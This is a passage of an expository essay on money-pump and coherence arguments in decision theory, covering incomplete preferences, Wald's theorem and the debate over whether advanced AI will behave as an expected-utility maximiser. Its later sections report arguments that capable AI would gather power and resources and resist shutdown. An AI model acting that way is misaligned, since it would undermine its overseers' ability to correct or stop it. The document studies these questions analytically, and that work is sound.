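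It is much less clear what the agent *should* do. It could plan to stop at a million dollars, but when it got there it would have the same reason to take one more dollar as it had at every earlier step. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that it should walk away with nothing, because any other stopping point is arbitrary and the agent wouldn't stick to it. This suggestion is hard to accept, since the agent could have had a million dollars.

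Wherever the agent stops, it misses a sure gain, because it could have gained more by stopping later. Gustafsson concludes that paying for what one could have kept is a sign of irrationality, but that missing a sure gain is not. Rabinowicz suggests that the two are equally bad. In his reverse money pump, the barista pays the coffee drinker ten cents for each trade to a cup she likes less, first from one lump of sugar to two, then from two to three, and then from three back to one. If she refuses any trade, the trading ends. She refuses the first trade and misses the 30 cents that she could have had along with her original cup.

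The endless series doesn't settle this disagreement. Every agent that prefers more money to less misses a sure gain in it, so missing one can't count against any particular set of preferences. Rabinowicz's case has only three offers, and a drinker who ranked the cups without a cycle could gain the 30 cents if the payments were large enough to outweigh her preferences between cups. With payments as small as ten cents, though, she too might refuse a worse cup at the first offer unless she looked ahead to the third.

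## Can an agent without complete preferences avoid sure losses?

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and for the full version of independence assume completeness, so they depend on whether he can defend it. The economist Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rationality requires completeness. Someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefer the gamble when the chances are swapped, and still decline to say at exactly what probability the preference changes.

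### Gaps and ties

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman describes Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks and loves both. She would gladly give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. But when someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, she prefers neither making the trade nor keeping what she has. She isn't indifferent either. If she were, one more matchstick would make her want the trade, but she still prefers neither option when offered five matchsticks for the two marbles.

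Mira has a *preferential gap*, which means that she has no preference between two options, even if one is slightly improved. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's example is someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg might not change that. But if the choice were between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one would make the person prefer it.

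An agent that always has to choose something can still have gaps in its preferences, because its choice may be arbitrary. Picking the album today doesn't show that the agent prefers it. To find out whether the agent is indifferent, we have to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent now reliably picks that one.

### A pump for completeness

Suppose an agent owns the egg. It prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar, but has no preference between the album and either of these. A trader first offers to swap the egg for the album for free. If the agent accepts, he offers to swap them back for a dollar. The agent's preferences permit it to accept both offers, which would leave it with the same egg and one dollar less. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

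The pump assumes that an agent may choose either side of a gap regardless of what it chose before. Even then, its preferences don't *force* it to lose anything, because it can refuse either offer, though the trader might still end up with an egg in place of an album.

Gustafsson thinks a careful agent would refuse the first swap. If it accepts both offers, it has made a mistake. The second choice can't be the mistake, because the agent has no preference between the two things it can still get, so the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson argues that whether the first swap is a mistake can't depend on what the agent does later.

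This caution exposes the agent to a longer pump, in which the trader makes up to four offers and stops when the agent accepts one. We assume fees of a dollar or two don't close the gap. The table starts from the last offer.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: swap for the album, for $1 | album less $1 | egg | either |
| Third: swap for the album, free | album | egg, or album less $1 | accept |
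| Second: pay $2 to end the dealing | egg less $2 | album | either |
| First: pay $1 to end the dealing | egg less $1 | album, or egg less $2 | accept |

At the first and third offers, refusing might lead to something the agent likes less than what it would get by accepting, and can't lead to anything it likes more. A cautious agent therefore pays a dollar at the start, although it could have kept the egg without paying by refusing all four offers.

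### Thornley's policy

In 2023, Thornley proposed a policy that protects an agent with gaps in its preferences. Once the agent has turned down an option, it never chooses anything it considers strictly worse than that option. In the two-offer pump, an agent that swaps the egg for the album has turned down the egg. It then won't take the egg less a dollar, so it keeps the album and pays nothing.

The policy also stops the longer pump. By the fourth offer, the agent has turned down the album at no cost, so it won't pay a dollar for it. At the second offer, it has turned down the egg minus a dollar, so it won't take the egg minus two dollars. An agent that foresees this knows that if it refuses the first offer, it will end up with the egg or the album at no cost, so it has no reason to pay.

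The resolute coffee drinker also avoids paying, but she has to refuse three lumps of sugar when she would rather have them. Thornley's agent never has to act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it uses backward induction. His proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. Since it looked ahead, it would have turned down X only if it didn't prefer X to both of them.
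2. The policy can conflict with its preferences only by ruling out one of these, say Y, when the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. The policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent then also prefers X to Z.
4. So it prefers X to both Y and Z, which contradicts step 1.

Gustafsson can reply that the policy violates decision-tree separability, because the lost egg still affects what the agent chooses. But violating separability is much less of a problem here than in the coffee case. The agent uses its history only to choose between options that its preferences leave open. If it may make such a choice by tossing a coin, it can surely make it by remembering what it turned down.

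Without the assumption of transitivity, an agent may pay to have fewer options. Suppose an agent prefers the egg to a vase and the vase to the album, but has a gap between the egg and the album. It can have the egg or the album. If it takes the album, a trader will offer it the vase for a cent and then the egg for another cent. The agent foresees that taking the album would leave it with the egg and two cents less, so it takes the egg. It would even pay one cent for the egg at the start, although it might have taken the album if there were no later offers. Thornley agrees that paying to have fewer options looks irrational, but the agent never ends up with something worse, by its own preferences, than another result it could have had.

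### Petersen's proof

Petersen (2023) generalizes the idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it. An *invulnerable* agent is both, although any opportunistic agent is already unexploitable.

Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, applies to whole plans. The agent takes the plans it now finds acceptable and rules out any that were strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. It uses the rule only to choose between plans that it considers equally good or can't rank, so the rule never requires it to choose against a preference.

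The preferences only have to satisfy *strong acyclicity*, not transitivity. Strong acyclicity forbids any cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference. This alone makes the agent unexploitable when it knows what each choice leads to, even if it never looks ahead, because a forced loss would require such a cycle. To be opportunistic, the agent must also follow the new rule. An agent that follows it and plans afresh at every step is opportunistic if it knows the results of its choices. It remains so under uncertainty as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses the rule with backward induction doesn't need that condition on probabilities. Petersen assumes that the agent's probabilities are precise and its decision problems are finite.

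### The theorems usually cited

Writers on AI safety had often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to make dominated choices. Thornley's policy was part of his argument against this claim. He checked the theorems these writers cited and found that none of them shows this.

| Theorem | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent is an expected-utility maximiser exactly when it satisfies the four axioms | Any link to dominated choices |
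| Savage | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any link to dominated choices |
| Dutch book theorem and converse | Betting prices allow a sure loss exactly when they break the laws of probability | Any requirement that preferences be complete |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and dominated choices |
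| Wald's Complete Class Theorem | Undominated policies are those that maximise expected utility | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms to losses, but they depend on premises such as decision-tree separability, which people can reasonably reject.

One critic answered that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem as an example. Let A(v, w) be the amount that the agent would pay to move from situation v to situation w, and suppose that the payments on a round trip never add up to more than zero. Then if the agent would pay to move from situation 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, it must demand money to move from 3 back to 1. The critic acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because A puts a price on every move. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles. By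 the end, the two agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether anyone had made the mistake Thornley described.

### Wald's Complete Class Theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald's theorem comes closest to what Thornley said was missing. It concerns *policies*, which specify what to do after each possible observation. Here, one policy dominates another if it does better in at least one state and worse in none. Suppose there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent may also choose among policies at random. The theorem is that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

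For example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella after seeing a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it rains. Carrying it has a utility of 10 in rain and 5 in dry weather, and leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather.

| Policy | Average utility in rain | Average utility in dry weather | Best if the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
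| Always carry it | 10 | 5 | 2/3 or more |
| Never carry it | 0 | 10 | 1/9 or less |
| Follow the forecast | 8 | 9 | 1/9 to 2/3 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 2 | 6 | never |

Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite. It also dominates tossing a coin to choose between always and never carrying the umbrella, which averages 5 in rain and 7.5 in dry weather.

If a policy has the highest average utility under positive probabilities, nothing can dominate it, because a dominating policy would have a higher average. To prove the converse, we plot each policy as a point, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in dry weather on the other. Random mixtures of policies fill in the shape between the points. Anything that dominates a given policy lies above it, to its right, or both. If the policy is undominated, that region doesn't overlap the shape, so we can draw a straight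 line between them through the policy's point. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states. Neither weight can be negative, because the region extends upwards and to the right without end, and with finitely many policies we can always choose a line that makes both positive. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are the probabilities. Equal weights work for following the forecast, which then averages 8.5, against 7.5, 5 and 4 for the other policies.

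This proof derives the agent's probabilities but assumes its utilities. It plots each policy as a point, using a single number for the policy's utility in each state. An agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album has no such numbers, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Thornley had criticised, tried to supply the missing assumptions. He argued that the usual money pump works on anyone with cyclic preferences, and that anyone with a gap between two goods will let him swap them in whichever direction completes a pump. He claimed that these two arguments, added to Wald's theorem, give at least one coherence theorem and so refute Thornley. Thornley replied that the first argument establishes only acyclicity, not transitivity, and that his own policy blocks the second. This reply works against Yudkowsky's proof, because an agent with a gap doesn't have to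 agree to every swap.

Yudkowsky compared this to pointing at a rock and saying that nobody can exploit it because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser but also isn't dominated. Thornley pointed out that a rock's behaviour fits complete preferences, since we can treat the rock as indifferent between everything. An agent with gaps in its preferences may want many things. Someone else in the discussion suggested an agent that prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if it has at least as many of each fruit and more of one, and that otherwise follows Thornley's policy. Yudkowsky also said that passing up free money counts as being dominated, which is a harder test for agents with gaps.

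### Markets and committees

The AI researcher John Wentworth had earlier argued that agents with gaps in their preferences are common. In a market, each trader may be an expected-utility maximiser, but a trade happens only if both sides agree to it. The market therefore accepts changes that benefit some traders and harm none, and has no preference about the rest. A committee whose members can each veto a proposal works the same way. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* gives this picture a formal basis by showing that, without completeness, a standard set of axioms leads to preferences represented by a set of expected utilities rather than a single one.

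Mira's preferences fit those of a committee of two. One member values a matchstick at 3 and a marble at 1, and the other does the reverse.

| Change | Matchstick lover | Marble lover |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 4 matchsticks, lose 2 marbles | +10 | −2 |
| Gain 5 matchsticks, lose 2 marbles | +13 | −1 |
| Lose 2 matchsticks, gain 4 marbles | −2 | +10 |
| First and third changes together | +8 | +8 |

A member vetoes each of the first three changes, but both members want the last one. Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that such a committee has a reason to get rid of the gaps in its preferences. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the committee is offered the first change or the third. The members gain nothing if they veto whatever comes up, but each gains 4 on average if they agree beforehand to accept it. This agreement makes the committee act as if it had a preference it lacked.

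The geometry of Wald's theorem also applies to committees if we put the members' utilities on the axes in place of the states. The same straight line then gives a weight to each member. Suppose a committee can commit to any policy, including random ones. Then every policy that it can't improve for one member without harming another maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so a committee that chooses such a policy behaves like a single expected-utility maximiser.

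A single person with gaps in their preferences may not have the same reason to make this agreement. Lederman calls the coin toss between the two trades the Hard Game, and asks whether Mira should prefer it to what she has. She doesn't prefer either of its results to what she has, and she doesn't care about gambling for its own sake, so she seems to have no basis for preferring the game. But Lederman also finds an argument for preferring it, which assumes that each extra marble or matchstick matters to her as much as the last and that she is neutral about risk.

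1. She is then indifferent between what she has and a coin toss to gain or lose four matchsticks. The same is true of a coin toss to gain or lose four marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that gives her each of those four results with equal probability.
3. Now improve the die. Where she would lose four matchsticks, give her four marbles as well, and where she would lose four marbles, give her four matchsticks as well. She must prefer this game to what she has.
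4. In two of the four results she now gains four matchsticks, and loses two marbles on average. In the other two she gains four marbles, and loses two matchsticks on average. If we replace each pair with its average, we get the Hard Game.

Lederman concludes that people who accept gaps in preferences must either give up independence or accept that Mira can prefer a gamble without preferring any of its results. The case for contracting requires the second option, which is easy to accept for a committee because its two members each expect to gain. Mira has no such members, so the argument has to rely on independence, and Gustafsson's defence of the full version of that axiom assumed completeness.

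Refusing the Hard Game looks worse if the game is repeated. If Mira had enough marbles and matchsticks to cover her losses and played a hundred rounds, the probability that she would finish with more of both would be above 99.9 per cent. An agent that evaluates its plan for all hundred rounds together would have to take that likely gain into account.

### Does the policy fill in the gaps?

Some critics think that Thornley's policy in effect completes an agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up the egg, it will always choose the album over the egg less a dollar, and one critic saw no difference between that and coming to prefer the album. Thornley answered that the agent has formed a preference if a preference is just a pattern of reliable choice. But a preference might also involve taking opportunities to make the preferred result more likely, and the policy doesn't require that.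 The critic then suggested replacing the second offer with a choice between two lotteries over the album and the egg less a dollar. An agent that doesn't care which lottery gives it the better chance of the album could still run a high risk of paying a dollar to get its own egg back.

Petersen distinguishes the options that an agent's preferences permit from the one it takes. In his example, a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay. We can now predict where it will end up, but its preferences also permitted going to the water. Wentworth replied that on this account the agent picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. He cares about behaviour because he wants to know whether gaps in an AI system's preferences could make it willing to be shut down.

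Both descriptions seem right. Over a single series of choices, we may not be able to tell the agent from an expected-utility maximiser. The difference shows when the agent faces the same series again. If we add a dollar to the egg, an agent that had been indifferent will now always choose it, while an agent with a gap in its preferences may still choose the album.

Petersen also considers agents that discover new choices as they go. If the new choices lead only to results that were already available, all the gaps in the agent's preferences remain. If new results appear, some gaps may close in practice. Petersen sorts the results into groups so that the agent can compare any two results within a group and none across groups. He proves that however many new choices the agent discovers, its choice stays arbitrary among at least as many results as there are groups.

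This limit holds only if comparability is transitive, which is a strong condition. Someone who can't compare the egg with the album would probably prefer the egg plus a million dollars to either. The egg and the album are then both comparable with a third option but not with each other, so we can't sort the options into separate groups, and the proof doesn't apply.

### Missing a sure gain

We can reverse the first pump to test whether Thornley's policy also secures sure gains. The agent owns the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album. If the agent accepts, the trader will then offer to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Thornley's policy allows the agent to refuse the first swap and miss a sure gain of a dollar, because the agent hasn't yet turned anything down. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans, and keeping the egg is strictly worse than making both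 swaps, so it must accept the first swap, though it may then keep the album.

If Mira is offered her two trades one after the other, she can refuse both and miss a sure gain of two matchsticks and two marbles, much as Elga's agent could miss a certain $5. If she knows that both offers are coming, Petersen's rule again prevents this. It lets her make one or both of the trades, but doesn't let her refuse both.

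Planning ahead can't help her if the second trade comes as a surprise. She may already have refused the first, and her preferences then permit her to refuse the second. Petersen points out that agents with complete preferences can also discover too late that a different choice would have led to something better. But an agent that values the two goods at a fixed rate, with each extra one worth as much as the last, would want at least one of the trades even without planning ahead. Similarly, an agent with a single probability for rain takes at least one of Elga's bets.

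Agents with gaps in their preferences can also pass up money in a single choice. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone puts a dollar in the left box. The left box seems plainly better, because both boxes have the same chance of holding either item and only the left one has the dollar. But the agent has no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album, or between the album plus a dollar and the egg. If rationality permits any choice that is certain not to give the agent a result it likes less than the alternative, the agent may take the right box.

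Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that rationality requires the agent to take the dollar, because the left box offers results the agent prefers, with the same chances. Thornley's policy doesn't require this, since the agent hasn't turned down any earlier option.

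## Do these arguments show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility?

Most of the arguments so far concern how an agent *ought* to choose. Some writers on AI also use them to predict how very capable systems *will* choose. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro did so in papers from 2007 and 2008, as did Yudkowsky in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

One of Omohundro's examples is a money pump without a trader. Someone who would rather be in Berkeley than in San Francisco, in San Jose than in Berkeley, and in San Francisco than in San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. An AI system with preferences like these would use up resources that it could have spent on something it wanted. The argument runs as follows:

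1. An agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser makes dominated choices, which waste resources.
2. A highly capable AI system won't waste resources in any way that people could notice.
3. So a highly capable AI system will look to people like an expected-utility maximiser.

Writers who accept this typically also argue that such a system is likely to be dangerous. According to Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), they expect it to pursue goals, gather power and resources along the way, and resist being shut down. Thornley himself objects to step 1.

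Step 2 mentions what people could notice because, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very powerful system may sometimes go in circles. He answers that people won't spot a circle that is too hard for the machine to avoid. His conclusion is also more modest than some summaries of it. He calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and offers expected utility as what to expect "by default and barring special cases".

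Yudkowsky gives a lot of weight to the number of theorems that point to expected utility and the lack of similar theorems for its competitors. But several of the best-known theorems assume complete preferences, so their agreement can't show that a capable agent must have complete preferences.

### Lives, dollars and fruit

Yudkowsky illustrates step 1 with Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. Robert can buy a $100,000 dialysis machine that will save three lives, or a $1 million liver transplant that will save one. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives with less money. In general, if no single price per life fits all his choices, he is paying more to save some lives than he would need to save others he has turned down, so he could save more by moving the money.

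Some large purchases are exceptions. Robert can't take an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, however low its price per life. His choices also may not determine an exact price per life. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between, any price in that range fits his choices. He doesn't need to have a figure in mind, and he may find the idea of one offensive.

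In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice trades fruit.

| Trade | Apples she has | Oranges she has |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice would have three more apples if she had refused every trade. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most two, so no fixed exchange rate fits both trades.

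### Any behaviour maximises something

But perhaps Alice enjoys trading, or wanted this exact sequence of trades, just as someone who pays to travel in a circle may want the journey.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah turned this into a general objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any agent at all, and suppose we know its *policy*, meaning what it would do after every possible history of the world. Then define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

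U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever an agent does, it maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the action it takes at each step and less to any other action.

The construction needs a small correction if the agent can stop running. Suppose its policy leads it to break down after three steps, with a total score of 3. If it departs from the policy at the third step, it might survive and score 1 at each of a hundred later steps. We can fix this by giving the agent zero at every step after its first departure. Departing at the third step then gives it a total of 2, so following the policy is again best.

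Shah applies this to a robot that only twitches, and to an agent that always picks whichever option has the label "A". Each maximises some utility function, and it isn't clear what exploiting either would mean, but neither pursues a goal in any ordinary sense. So we can't infer that a system will gather resources or resist shutdown from the fact that it maximises *some* utility function. We also can't infer that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous, because an error that gives a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe may lead to nothing worse than a stubbed toe.

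It would be strange if the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implied that advanced AI is dangerous. Most of the theorem's axioms concern gambles, so in a world without chance, where an AI system could predict everything exactly, they would require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. A powerful AI system might be just as dangerous in that world, but nobody would try to derive the danger from transitivity.

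*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds Shah broadly correct but treats the issue as more complex than he does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals.

### What restricting the outcomes adds

Step 3 yields a prediction only if we limit what the agent can care about. One way is to define utility over snapshots of the world at a single time. Alice's trades then count as a mistake, because she ends up with fewer apples and the same number of oranges. But people care about more than snapshots. The mother who wants to toss a coin for the treat, for example, cares how her child came to have it. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would be narrower.

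Defenders of the argument more often appeal to resources. They take a coherence theorem to assume that the agent has something it can spend and would rather not waste, such as money, energy or time. We learn what the agent prefers from what it spends resources to get, and the theorem rules out spending more than it needed to. A bacterium looking for food has to use limited energy well, so such a theorem could yield a prediction about it that experiments could refute.

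This answers the charge of triviality, but it adds a premise with two parts:

- The agent has no preferences about how it uses the resources themselves.
- It does have preferences about other things that it could use them to change.

Robert satisfies both because he is stipulated to care about lives and not about dollars. The twitching robot doesn't satisfy the second. Proofs that capable agents will seek resources include a similar assumption. When Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares formalised Omohundro's claim that agents with very different goals would all want resources, they assumed that extra resources would let the agent achieve strictly higher utility. If the robot's utility depends only on twitching and it can already twitch perfectly, extra resources can't increase its utility.

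Alex Turner instead drew the agent's rewards at random. He showed that, for most of the resulting reward functions, an agent that cares enough about the distant future tends to steer towards situations from which it can reach more final outcomes. Some reward functions make twitching the best behaviour, but they are unusual under his assumptions. Developers don't choose rewards at random, so how far this result applies to real systems depends on how they do choose them.

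There are reasons to expect the extra premise to hold for many AI systems. Developers want systems that get things done, and they often train them by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the score depends on results, training will tend to remove any preference for going in circles. A system also can't store a separate arbitrary action for every possible history, because the list would be larger than the physical universe. These facts about engineering and physics may make the prediction likely, but they don't follow from the theorem.

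Even an agent that cares about results may care only about a narrow range of them. Chess programs became far better than any human player without trying to shut down other software on the same computer to free up memory. The outcomes for such a program are positions on a board. One could answer that a chess program works within rules its makers gave it, whereas a more general system would build its own model of the world and find that computers and money are useful. That seems plausible, but it is again a claim about how the system works.

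### Incoherence as a reason to change

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that Shah's objection proves less than many readers suppose, for two reasons. First, the objection concerns what is logically possible, but coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others without ruling any out. Second, whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can make up a utility function for it.

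Her example is Assistant-Bot, which is arranging a gym membership for its user. It first offers $5 a week for the basic membership. It then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't use the gym in the mornings, although $5 would have bought the basic membership. An observer could suppose that Assistant-Bot likes agreeing to things, or likes prices with a larger sum of prime factors. But if it really wants a good membership and wants to save its user money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, even if an observer could explain its choices another way.

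To show that the inside matters, Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other is stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the outside, but the second will probably drive off once its couple settle their argument.

Grace expects an agent's preferences to change little as it becomes more coherent. If it has been treating a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will more likely settle on twelve than start to value something unrelated, such as riding dolphins. She also expects it to waste less, just as a company gets more done under any one chief executive than when it rotates through three with conflicting plans. So she thinks agents will usually pursue their goals more forcefully as they become more coherent, and few will turn into something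 like the twitching robot.

This is a better argument than the original, because it doesn't depend on every incoherent agent suffering a loss. But it depends on something inside the agent that counts as a preference apart from its behaviour, and Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious what this would be in a machine. One commenter on her post argued that this was the main gap, because everything maximises utility if we define that by behaviour alone. The commenter said we first need an account of what it would mean for a system to maximise utility *internally*, and that adding probabilities doesn't provide one.

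She also doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent but still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary of the debate, likewise treats a link between coherence and pursuing goals as possible but not logically necessary.

### Three sources of pressure

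An agent could become more coherent because it changes itself, because its makers train it to be, or because other agents take advantage of it. Each of these pressures can fail for its own reasons.

*Self-modification.* Assistant-Bot will correct itself only if it can notice the wasted dollar, cares about it, and can change its own preferences. Even then, the theorems don't determine which preference it should give up. The coffee drinker, for instance, could break her cycle at any point. Grace isn't sure that a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses that such agents often would. The pressure to reform is weakest for an agent with preferential gaps that follows Thornley's or Petersen's policy, because it has no loss to notice and so has less reason to fill in the gaps.

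During training, developers can remove incoherence that an AI system would never detect itself, as long as the incoherence lowers the training score. They may also want to remove coherent preferences. Suppose an AI system values a red ball more on Tuesdays, and buys one for $15 on behalf of a user who refused to pay $13 the day before. The system's preferences are consistent, but it and its user together could have done better, so the user has a reason to change the system.

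Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, pointed out in 2019 that training may fail to remove some kinds of incoherence. No developer can train a system on every situation it might meet, so a system could act coherently in familiar situations and incoherently in very different ones. Developers may also care about how much computation the system uses, in which case training could favour a rule that is occasionally inconsistent over a consistent one that needs more computation. Dai added that a system trained on a wide enough range of situations might learn to calculate expected utility explicitly, and would then continue to do so in unfamiliar ones.

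Other agents might exploit an incoherent agent and drain its resources, or outgrow it because they waste less. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the simple argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximised expected utility.

Showing that certain preferences are irrational doesn't show that advanced AI will lack them. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would lead to trouble in even one possible situation, however unlikely. But an AI system that never faces that situation loses nothing in it, so it is under no pressure to change. To predict how a system will behave, we need to know which offers it will receive, how often, and how much it could lose.

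### Do exploited people become more consistent?

Experiments on people offer some evidence about pressure from exploiters. Psychologists have found that many people choose a fairly safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern called a *preference reversal*. Suppose someone would rather have a 90 per cent chance of $10 than a 20 per cent chance of $45, but values the safe bet at $8 and the long shot at $12. A trader can then take $4 from them in three steps.

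| Trade | Person holds afterwards | Person's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the long shot at their own price | long shot | −$12 |
| Swaps it for the safe bet, which they prefer | safe bet | −$12 |
| Sells the safe bet at their own price | nothing | −$4 |

In an experiment published in 1990, the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded repeatedly against people who showed preference reversals, using the prices and choices those people had given. As the participants lost more money, the reversals became much less common.

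So pressure from an exploiter can make people more consistent, at least when the same person loses in the same way several times in quick succession and can see why. Those conditions favour learning, and the result doesn't show that the participants became more consistent about anything else. Someone could learn to make two prices consistent with one choice without acquiring a utility function that covers everything they care about.

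Outside the laboratory, exploiters also have to compete with one another. *Safety in Markets* (2007), by the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv, models consumers whose preferences can change over time and who can be wrong about how they will choose later. A trader with no competitors could exploit them. Laibson and Yariv proved that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with.

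Suppose a woman owns an apple that she will eat on Friday. On Monday she decides she would rather have a banana, and on Tuesday she wants the apple again. A lone trader could charge her ten cents for each swap, so she would end up with her apple and twenty cents less. But if rival traders undercut each other, the price will fall until it covers only the cost of making the swap. If apples and bananas have the same market price and swapping costs nothing, she gets her apple back for free.

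In a competitive market, people trade things of equal market value, and other traders quickly remove any predictable difference between today's prices and tomorrow's. A consumer who only trades can therefore change what they own but not its total value, so they can't end up with less of everything, which would be worth less.

This weakens the argument that exploiters will push agents to become coherent. If competition protects an incoherent agent from loss, it also removes the agent's reason to change. The theorem doesn't imply that the woman chooses well, and she may still end up with a fruit she'll regret on Friday. Competition also wouldn't stop Omohundro's traveller from wasting fuel and time, because even the cheapest taxi uses both. Such waste gives a stronger reason to expect change than exploitation does, since the agent loses the fuel and time whether or not anyone else profits.

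### Are more capable models more consistent?

If step 2 is right, AI systems should become more coherent as they become more capable. Hägele and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. To find out, they gave a model the same task many times and split its error into *bias*, the part that stays the same from run to run, and *variance*, the part that changes. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

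incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 100.

| Model's answers | Bias | Variance | Average squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 every time | 20 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 80 or 120, equally often | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The study found that errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several of them the larger, more capable models were more incoherent. Hägele and his colleagues concluded that making models larger probably won't by itself remove incoherence, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

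A critic on LessWrong soon objected that the paper overstates its case. Caution is warranted partly because a more capable model can score as more incoherent if its consistent errors shrink faster than its random ones. In the table, the model that answers 99 or 101 is far more accurate than the one that always answers 120, but it has the highest possible incoherence score. The study also appeared early in 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

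More importantly, this kind of incoherence is different from being open to a sure loss. A model that prices both rain tickets at 51 cents on every run has no variance, so it doesn't count as incoherent in the study's sense, but a bookmaker can still take two cents from it every time.

Conversely, a model can avoid a sure loss on each run but still be open to one across runs. Suppose it prices the rain ticket at 30 cents and the no-rain ticket at 70 cents on one run, and at 60 and 40 cents on another. Each pair adds up to a dollar, so neither run is open to a Dutch book alone. But a bettor can buy a rain ticket from the first run for 30 cents and sell it to the second for 60. The runs are like Jack and Jill, except that if one company has to settle both runs' bets, it loses 30 cents whether or not it rains.

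## Do the probabilities that language models state avoid sure loss?

Researchers test a language model for coherence by asking it for the probabilities of several related events, treating its answers as prices for hypothetical bets, and working out whether a bettor could profit whatever happened. They can do this without waiting to find out which events occur.

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths found that language models gave incoherent probabilities, but they only looked at simple cases with two events. Newer studies cover more events and stronger models, and some also test how models change their answers given new evidence.

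### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on stock prices. They picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 cases. In each case they gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked about the next day's return. They measured returns in standard deviations and split them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "below −1" or "from −1 to 1". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, to four decimal places.

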